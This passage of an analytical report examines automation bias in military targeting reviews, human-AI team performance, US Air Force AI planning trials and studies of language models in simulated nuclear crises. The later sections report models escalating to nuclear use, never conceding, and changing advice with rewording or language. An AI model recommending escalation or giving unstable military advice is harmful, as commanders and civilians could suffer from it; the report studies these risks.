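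Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with a moderate background in AI switched their answers 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make some officers easier to mislead, although the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

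Future officers did better than the public on the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the task in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covers the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Both figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

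The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

West Point's training may explain the gap, but the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were also students answering a twelve-minute questionnaire for a small amount of course credit. The workshop trusted experienced commanders, but nobody in this sample had yet commanded a unit as an officer.

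### How often people reject right advice

An officer can also err by distrusting a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The cadets seemed about as prone to this as the public, rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of cases, compared with 45.1 per cent for the public.

Both figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 such rounds for the cadets. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and about 44 per cent of those rounds included AI advice, which makes about 519 rounds with advice in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed, and a cadet who was already right had no reason to switch. The finding on wrong advice still holds, because the cadets were probably right more often at first and so had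 more chances to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, yet they did so less often.

Stronger evidence of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. A Carnegie Endowment account (2026), apparently by one of the researchers, adds that they found no automation bias in this setting, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

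The result is evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system proposes, but it doesn't show that they will catch its errors. An officer who rejects every fourth recommendation without reading it catches a quarter of the errors, but she also rejects a quarter of the good recommendations. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, she would make 275 mistakes, compared with 50 if she approved everything. Her review helps only if she is much more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one.

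*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy in which 81 trainee officers controlled a simulated remote gun. Each officer watched 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of an image-recognition program, and the researchers made some of the labels wrong.

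The labels made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' performance, whether right or wrong. The trainees needed the help that right labels could have given. In one series of clips, they made more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also told everyone that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

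Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust their own eyes more than a label. The trainees could see the stranger for themselves, an advantage the Patriot crew in the Tornado case did not have.

None of these experiments reproduces the career pressures on an officer. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that commanders who follow their own judgement and turn out to be wrong may look negligent, while those who followed the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. An officer who would reject a doubtful target in an experiment might therefore approve one in a real headquarters.

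### When a person improves on the machine

There is far more evidence from outside the armed forces on whether people and AI do better together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the arrangement the workshop wanted.

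The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a medium to large gain) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

Much depends on who is better at the task to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI alone beat people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the difference in plain percentages of correct answers:

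| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. In the bird task, people working with the AI cut its errors from 27 in 100 to 10. In the hotel review task, they raised its errors to 31 in 100, a result much like that of the officer who catches 20 per cent of the errors.

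Whether a commander's review helps may therefore depend on the subject. She may well improve on a program's estimate of how far a tired battalion can march, but do harm by overruling a good program on what a satellite image shows. As software improves, her review will probably help on fewer subjects, unless she has information that the software lacks.

The averages come from experiments whose results varied widely. Few of the tasks resembled combat, and the AI systems date from mid-2023 or earlier.

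The results also depended on the type of task. People and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone when they had to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to do better when they wrote or designed something (*g* = 0.19), though this gain could be due to chance. Approving or rejecting a target is a choice between fixed options, while drafting an order is closer to the writing and design tasks.

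### How the Army and the Navy prepared their crews

The experiments mostly test individuals, but a military also decides how its crews train and which operating mode they normally use. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis. Both systems offer similar manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes.

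The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because crews have very little time to respond to ballistic missiles. Critics said crew training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. Patriot had also earned a strong reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews came to trust the system even in semi-automatic mode, which was used in some of the 2003 incidents and required a person to confirm the shot.

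The Navy tended to rely more on its sailors than on automation. Several qualified people help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that their IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that gave no reply.

Yet in 1988 an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before. Using the information from Aegis, a machine that fired only at descending military aircraft would presumably not have fired.

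Under the Navy's 1991 manual, written after that disaster, crews were also to assume that a contact was an enemy if they had little time and got no correct IFF reply. The crew of the Gettysburg made that assumption about two American jets in 2024, not knowing that their ship's IFF had failed. A general warning that equipment can fail helps only if the crew can tell when it has failed.

A Patriot crew that has practised only fast approval and an Aegis crew that identifies tracks by hand would both satisfy a rule that requires human approval, so the rule alone doesn't determine how carefully a crew checks the machine. The comparison can't show which service's approach is safer, because the crews had different missions and there were too few accidents.

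### When the reviewer relies on the same record

A reviewer has to check a recommendation against something. If she looks up the building in the database that the software used, she is comparing the record with itself. At Minab, several people reviewed a target, but all relied on the same outdated classification. Their skill made little difference because they could not see the error in that source.

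Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations come from outdated records that the reviewer also consults. She still catches 8 of the other 10 errors but none of these 40, so her overall rate falls from 80 to 16 per cent. Although she is as careful as before, she now does slightly worse than the officer who catches 20 per cent.

A common response to such mistakes is to add a second reviewer. The table assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, that either can reject a recommendation, and that each wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the good ones.

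| Review of 1,000 recommendations | Wrong ones accepted | Good ones rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer with separate sources | 10 | 28.5 | 38.5 |
| Two reviewers with separate sources | 2 | 56.1 | 58.1 |
| One reviewer who shares the outdated records | 42 | 28.5 | 70.5 |
| Two reviewers who share the outdated records | 40.4 | 56.1 | 96.5 |

A second reviewer with separate sources removes eight of the ten remaining errors. This may justify the extra wrong rejections when a mistaken attack is much worse than a missed target. One with shared records removes fewer than two and rejects almost 28 more good recommendations. The list also looks safer to the commander because two people have signed it.

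### How much time a review gets

Checking a target against separate sources takes time. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the pace discussed earlier, a single reviewer has 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers sharing the work have about 29 minutes per target, which is enough to open a recent image and search for the building online.

Each target gets 29 minutes only if all twenty desks are occupied around the clock. With eight-hour shifts, that takes 60 trained people. If the headquarters has only 20 in total, about seven are on duty at any moment, and each target gets less than 10 minutes. The time also falls below 10 minutes if all twenty desks are occupied but three people have to examine each target separately.

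A headquarters could spend more time reviewing some targets than others. Twenty reviewers have 480 hours between them in a day. If they spend 5 minutes on each of 900 routine targets, they use 75 hours and have about four hours for each of the remaining 100. In four hours, an analyst might get a new image or call someone who knows the area. But the headquarters first has to pick the right 100, and the age of the evidence is a better guide for this than the software's confidence.

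### What might make people better at checking

One proposal is for officers to write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. They can then compare the two and look more closely at any disagreement. The aircraft experiments can't show whether this works, because every participant answered before receiving advice, which left no group that saw the advice first for comparison. There is some indirect support in a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in Kahn and colleagues' West Point study, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently.

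Answering first also has drawbacks. An officer who has committed to an answer may defend it even when the machine is right. Answering first takes longer, and if she relies on the same database as the software, she will probably make the same mistake.

The case for giving reviewers independent sources is stronger, although it is based more on reasoning and past accidents than on controlled trials. Wrong labels did not measurably mislead the Australian trainees, who had their own view of the scene. The Vincennes case shows that a crew under attack may misread even a good source.

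Instructors could also plant errors in training data, as the discussion of the workshop's simulators suggested. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Planted errors would give her a reason to check, and with immediate feedback she would get the practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. These studies don't show whether the skill would carry over from the classroom to war.

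An army could plant errors to measure how often its reviewers catch them. If they catch 12 of 50, the catch rate is 24 per cent, and allowing for chance, the true rate probably lies between 14 and 37 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below the 57 per cent needed in the earlier example. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch absurd coordinates may still miss a school listed in the database as a barracks. An army should also keep planted errors out of live target lists, where a missed one could lead to a real attack.

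The evidence on explanations is mixed. They reduced distrust in the Israeli experiments, and the Carnegie Endowment's account says that more detailed information removed the gap between the groups. But across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected performance. Both results can be true, because an explanation that makes officers more willing to accept advice helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* notes that language models can also invent justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

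A limit on the number of targets sent for review is the simplest remedy to enforce, and the other remedies depend on it, because nobody can form a separate judgement or consult another source in 86 seconds. There is little direct evidence on the right limit. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed from the easier ones in more than time, and seven seconds is far shorter than a normal staff review. An army could find its own limit by giving trained reviewers 20, 50 and then 100 test targets a day, including planted errors, and recording how many errors they catch and how many good targets they reject. If their decisions are no better than the machine's at 50 a day, a headquarters that sends them 100 needs more reviewers or fewer targets.

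## Whether current AI systems give sound military advice

Officers have to check a machine's advice more carefully the more often it is wrong. In 2015, participants in the Istanbul workshop thought AI might not be mature enough for decisions about whether to kill. AI has improved a great deal since then, and in a 2025 US Air Force trial the best tool produced workable plans about twice as often as the people it competed with. But that trial used short planning problems and carefully prepared data. Language models still often change their advice on questions of war and peace when someone repeats or rewords the question.

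### How a language model writes a plan

A language model is a large neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to give answers that people find useful or that pass automatic checks. To answer a question, the model scores every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a complete plan is the product of all these steps:

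$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is everything the staff has given the model (such as the order and a list of units), $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the plan. Each token depends on $q$ and on the tokens before it.

Suppose a staff asks a model how to attack across a river, and the model has so far written "The main attack will cross in the". It gives "north" a score of 2 and "south" a score of 1.5. If these are the only candidates, the usual conversion from scores to probabilities makes "north" 62 per cent likely, so the model recommends the north in about 62 of 100 runs. When it writes "north", it then produces artillery positions and a timetable to match, and the plan reads as though someone had compared both crossings. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may compare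 the crossings there. This often improves the answer, but the model also writes the reasoning one token at a time.

This process does not guarantee a feasible plan. A model might write that the fuel trucks leave at 04:30, drive 40 km at 20 km an hour and refuel the tanks at 06:00. Each part looks normal in a military order, but the trucks would not arrive until 06:30. A clear, detailed timetable from a human staff is some evidence that somebody worked out the march, but a language model can write an equally clear one without doing so. The brigade at Fort Polk found travel times in its AI drafts that were off by up to an hour.

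Developers can connect the model to a route calculator and a fuel table, and reject any plan that fails these checks. This works well for limits that someone has listed, but it can't show that the enemy will behave as the plan assumes.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that armies should confine each language model used for decision support to a defined set of tasks, though they see nothing wrong in principle with this use. They worry about early products marketed as able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, write plans and send commands to a drone through one chat window. Officers would probably use such a product for tasks nobody had tested it on.

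### The Air Force's planning trials

The best public data on AI planning come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments in which software teams build tools for the crews who direct air battles. The series began in April 2025 with a two-week event in Las Vegas, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. It is unclear how many of the tools are language models.

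In DASH-2, an Air Force test of AI targeting, crews had to choose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense (2025) calculates that the software generated options 400 times as fast. But Claude said not all of the software's options were workable. For example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

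According to the Pentagon's release on DASH-2, the software was about as accurate as people, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours for a single problem, so this many solutions are useful only if software can also discard the bad ones. The release also says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent in one case. Out of 6,000 solutions, that would reduce the number of invalid ones from 1,800 to fewer than 600.

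In DASH-3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting navy vessel. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard.

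| Trial | Task | People | AI tools | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accuracy about equal |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan for varied air, sea and electronic problems | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | People 48%, best tool 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons and plan | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, with a crew | No figure yet |

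The Air Force judged the DASH-3 plans itself, and the accounts don't mention any outside judges or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, acknowledged other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Planners working on familiar problems would probably have done better than 48 per cent.

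People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The people who did that work therefore deserve part of the credit for the tool's 97 per cent, and in a war somebody would have to do the same work before the tool could help. A fairer trial would also have given the human teams the tidied data.

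The comparison also sets the best tool against people in general. If all seven software teams had equally good tools, with a true success rate of 85 per cent, and the judges rated 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would still score about 93 per cent on average through luck. Luck can't explain the whole gap to 48 per cent, but the winner's figure probably overstates its true success rate.

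Even so, the result is impressive. Ohlund said people under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the computer did not. Crews in a real war would have the same difficulty. The trial is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can help a hurried crew combine a lot of correct information. It is much weaker evidence of how such a tool handles wrong data, because the accounts mention no planted errors or stale records, and organisers added weather problems by hand since the simulation could not fully include them.

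A viable plan is also not necessarily the best one. If a tool offers ten options and each independently has a 97 per cent chance of being viable, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one is not. The commander still has to identify any unviable options and choose among the rest. Ohlund said that none of the six company tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

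The follow-on trial in May 2026, called MASH, linked three tools. One identified objects, another matched weapons to them and a third wrote courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes an officer whose team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. Linking tools also lets errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the chain is right about 91 per cent of the time.

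The Air Force was still analysing the MASH data when DefenseScoop reported on the trial. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a DASH trial in which a Space Force officer led the crew and researchers measured workload. Neither account gives the share of plans that were workable, so the 97 per cent figure from 2025 still needs to be checked against newer results.

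### What language models do in simulated crises

Military decisions like whether to threaten a rival state often have no right answer, unlike factual questions such as whether a truck has enough fuel. Researchers have used simulated crises to see how language models handle these decisions.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations with invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but some escalated suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Those models are badly out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

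Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used much stronger models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached or passed each of four levels on this scale.

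| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model's percentages are based on only 14 sides played, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent is one case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from a rule that represented accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one. The column for tactical use may also overstate how often models used such weapons, because it appears to include models that skipped that level and went straight to threatening a strategic attack.

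Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to pass the tactical threshold, which it did in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. The deadline games also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. If the effect is real, it is troubling for staff work, because armies want AI most when time is short.

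None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when losing. At most they became less violent. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder to learn, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have discouraged concessions, since every match ended with a winner.

In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead of letting them lead a country. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models had to choose whether to avoid escalation, threaten force or use force, either conventional or nuclear. They recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the share that recommended either a nuclear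 threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model.

The share also varied with the country being advised. Across the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since countries have different nuclear policies and some of the differences may be appropriate. Their team comes from CSIS, a Washington research centre, and Scale AI, a company that markets AI tools to armed forces.

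*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found far higher launch rates with some of the same models. The scenario is a board game in which only one side has nuclear weapons, its leaders expect to win, and a launch brings immediate victory with no retaliation. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition.

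GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the design:

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leads a country, no deadline | Passed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne | Leads a country, with a deadline | Passed it in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real state | Recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |
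| Touchent | Advises a player in a board game who can win by launching | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |

The rows count different things, because a long game offers many chances to escalate and a single question offers only one. Still, the contrast shows that no single number reveals much about what GPT-5.2 would advise in a real headquarters. The model could look reckless to someone who read only Touchent, or restrained to someone who read only Jensen and colleagues.

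These results are also hard to compare with human performance, because none of the three studies gave the same problems to human experts. An earlier US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues did include experts and, according to Jensen and colleagues, found that models can be more aggressive than people. Most staff work also has little in common with these games. A brigade needs products such as a list of tasks or a march timetable, and a model that would launch missiles in a board game may still produce these well.

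### The same question in different words

Advice that changes for no good reason is harder for a commander to work with than advice that is consistently cautious or bold. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the answer options each time. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed on just 43 per cent of the questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

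The 43 per cent may sound worse than it is, because a model that gave its most common answer about 85 per cent of the time on every question would give the same answer all five times on only about 44 per cent of questions. But such a model would give the same answer at least four times on about 83 per cent of questions, and the real figure was 67 per cent, so the models must have been much less consistent on some questions than on others. A staff that asks a question only once can't tell whether the model would answer it consistently.

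Developers can remove most of this randomness by having the model always pick the most likely token. In the river example, it would then recommend the north every time. But if different wording changed the scores from 2 and 1.5 to 1.7 and 1.8, the model would recommend the south every time. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for written advice in a simulated crisis over the Taiwan Strait and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the ordinary randomness did.

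Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but Touchent found a similar weakness in newer ones. In the version of his game where the player was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. He also tested the English prompt with an added instruction about which language to reason in, which gave the model no new information about the military situation. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

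Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries stronger associations with the victims of nuclear weapons. Whatever the reason, an allied headquarters could get different advice in two of its working languages. The test had only 30 runs for each condition, but the difference between 40 and 93 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Consistency alone doesn't show whether advice is good or bad. Two good human staffs may recommend different plans, and both may work. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, with five matching answers on 72 per cent of questions, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

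A military staff can still use a model's inconsistency as a warning. It could ask for a recommendation five times in different words and have an officer look closely wherever the answers differ. Repeating the question adds little time, since a model may need only seconds for each answer, but this check will miss errors that the model makes every time.

### Risk, uncertainty and rare cases

Ogigau separates decisions under risk, where planners can reliably estimate the probabilities, from decisions under uncertainty, where they can't. Breakdowns in a convoy are a calculable risk. Suppose maintenance records show that each truck has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down on a certain march. If breakdowns are independent, at least 18 of 20 trucks will arrive about 92 per cent of the time. An army can check that figure against later marches and correct it.

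A commander can't be certain whether the enemy will defend a particular bridge, because the enemy hides its plans, may never have faced this situation before, and can change its mind if it learns what the other side expects. A language model asked for the probability will readily give a figure such as 70 per cent, but there may be no similar cases to check the figure against. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting what an enemy will do to predicting an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, where more data can't remove all the uncertainty. They also point out that few models of combat, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

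Neither software nor a commander can calculate the enemy's intentions, but software can help by showing which assumptions matter. Suppose a northern crossing would lead to 30 casualties if the enemy defends the bridge and 5 if it doesn't, while a southern road would lead to 12 either way. The northern crossing has fewer expected casualties only if the chance of a defended bridge is below 28 per cent. The commander doesn't need an exact probability, only a view on whether it is clearly above or below that threshold. If the commander can't tell, the southern road has the advantage that its casualties don't depend on whether the bridge is defended.

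Rare situations cause a related problem, because a model has few examples to learn from and testers have few cases to test it on. A high average score can hide poor performance in these situations. Suppose a tool faces 950 routine problems and 50 unusual ones. If it is right on 99 per cent of the routine problems and 59 per cent of the unusual ones, its average is 97 per cent. A commander who relied on that average when facing an unusual problem would greatly overestimate the tool's accuracy.

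### What result would justify wider delegation

The strongest evidence for wider delegation would be AI systems making serious errors less often than human staffs on problems new to both. Both would need the same data, in an equally usable form, and the same amount of time. DASH-3 came fairly close to such a test, so it is a good starting point for a stricter trial.

The problems should be new, so that they can't have appeared in the model's training data and developers can't have adjusted their tools to them. Some should be rare, and some should include outdated information or leave information out. The organisers should also ask each question in several ways. Outside judges should rate the plans without knowing who wrote them, and an editor should first put all the plans into the same style, so that fluent writing doesn't raise a plan's score.

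Comparisons between AI and human staffs should include staffs who use the AI tool as well as staffs who work without it. If an army decides not to delegate, its officers will usually still have the software, so outperforming people who lack it isn't enough to justify delegation. The AI has to do at least as well alone as it does with a person checking it.

The trial would also have to be large. To distinguish reliably between error rates of 3 and 6 per cent, the judges would need roughly 750 plans from each side. At 19 minutes a plan, one human team would need about 240 hours, but several teams could finish in a fortnight. Fatal errors are harder to measure because they are rarer. If a tool makes no fatal error in 300 independent test problems, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below 1 per cent. A tool that makes a thousand decisions a day could therefore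 still make up to ten fatal errors daily.

A good trial result would support delegating only the kind of decision tested. A tool that reliably matches weapons to targets may be poor at deciding whether to attack. Jensen and colleagues also limit their findings to the model versions they tested, and an army would have to do the same. After each model update, someone would have to repeat at least part of the trial before the new version made any final decisions.
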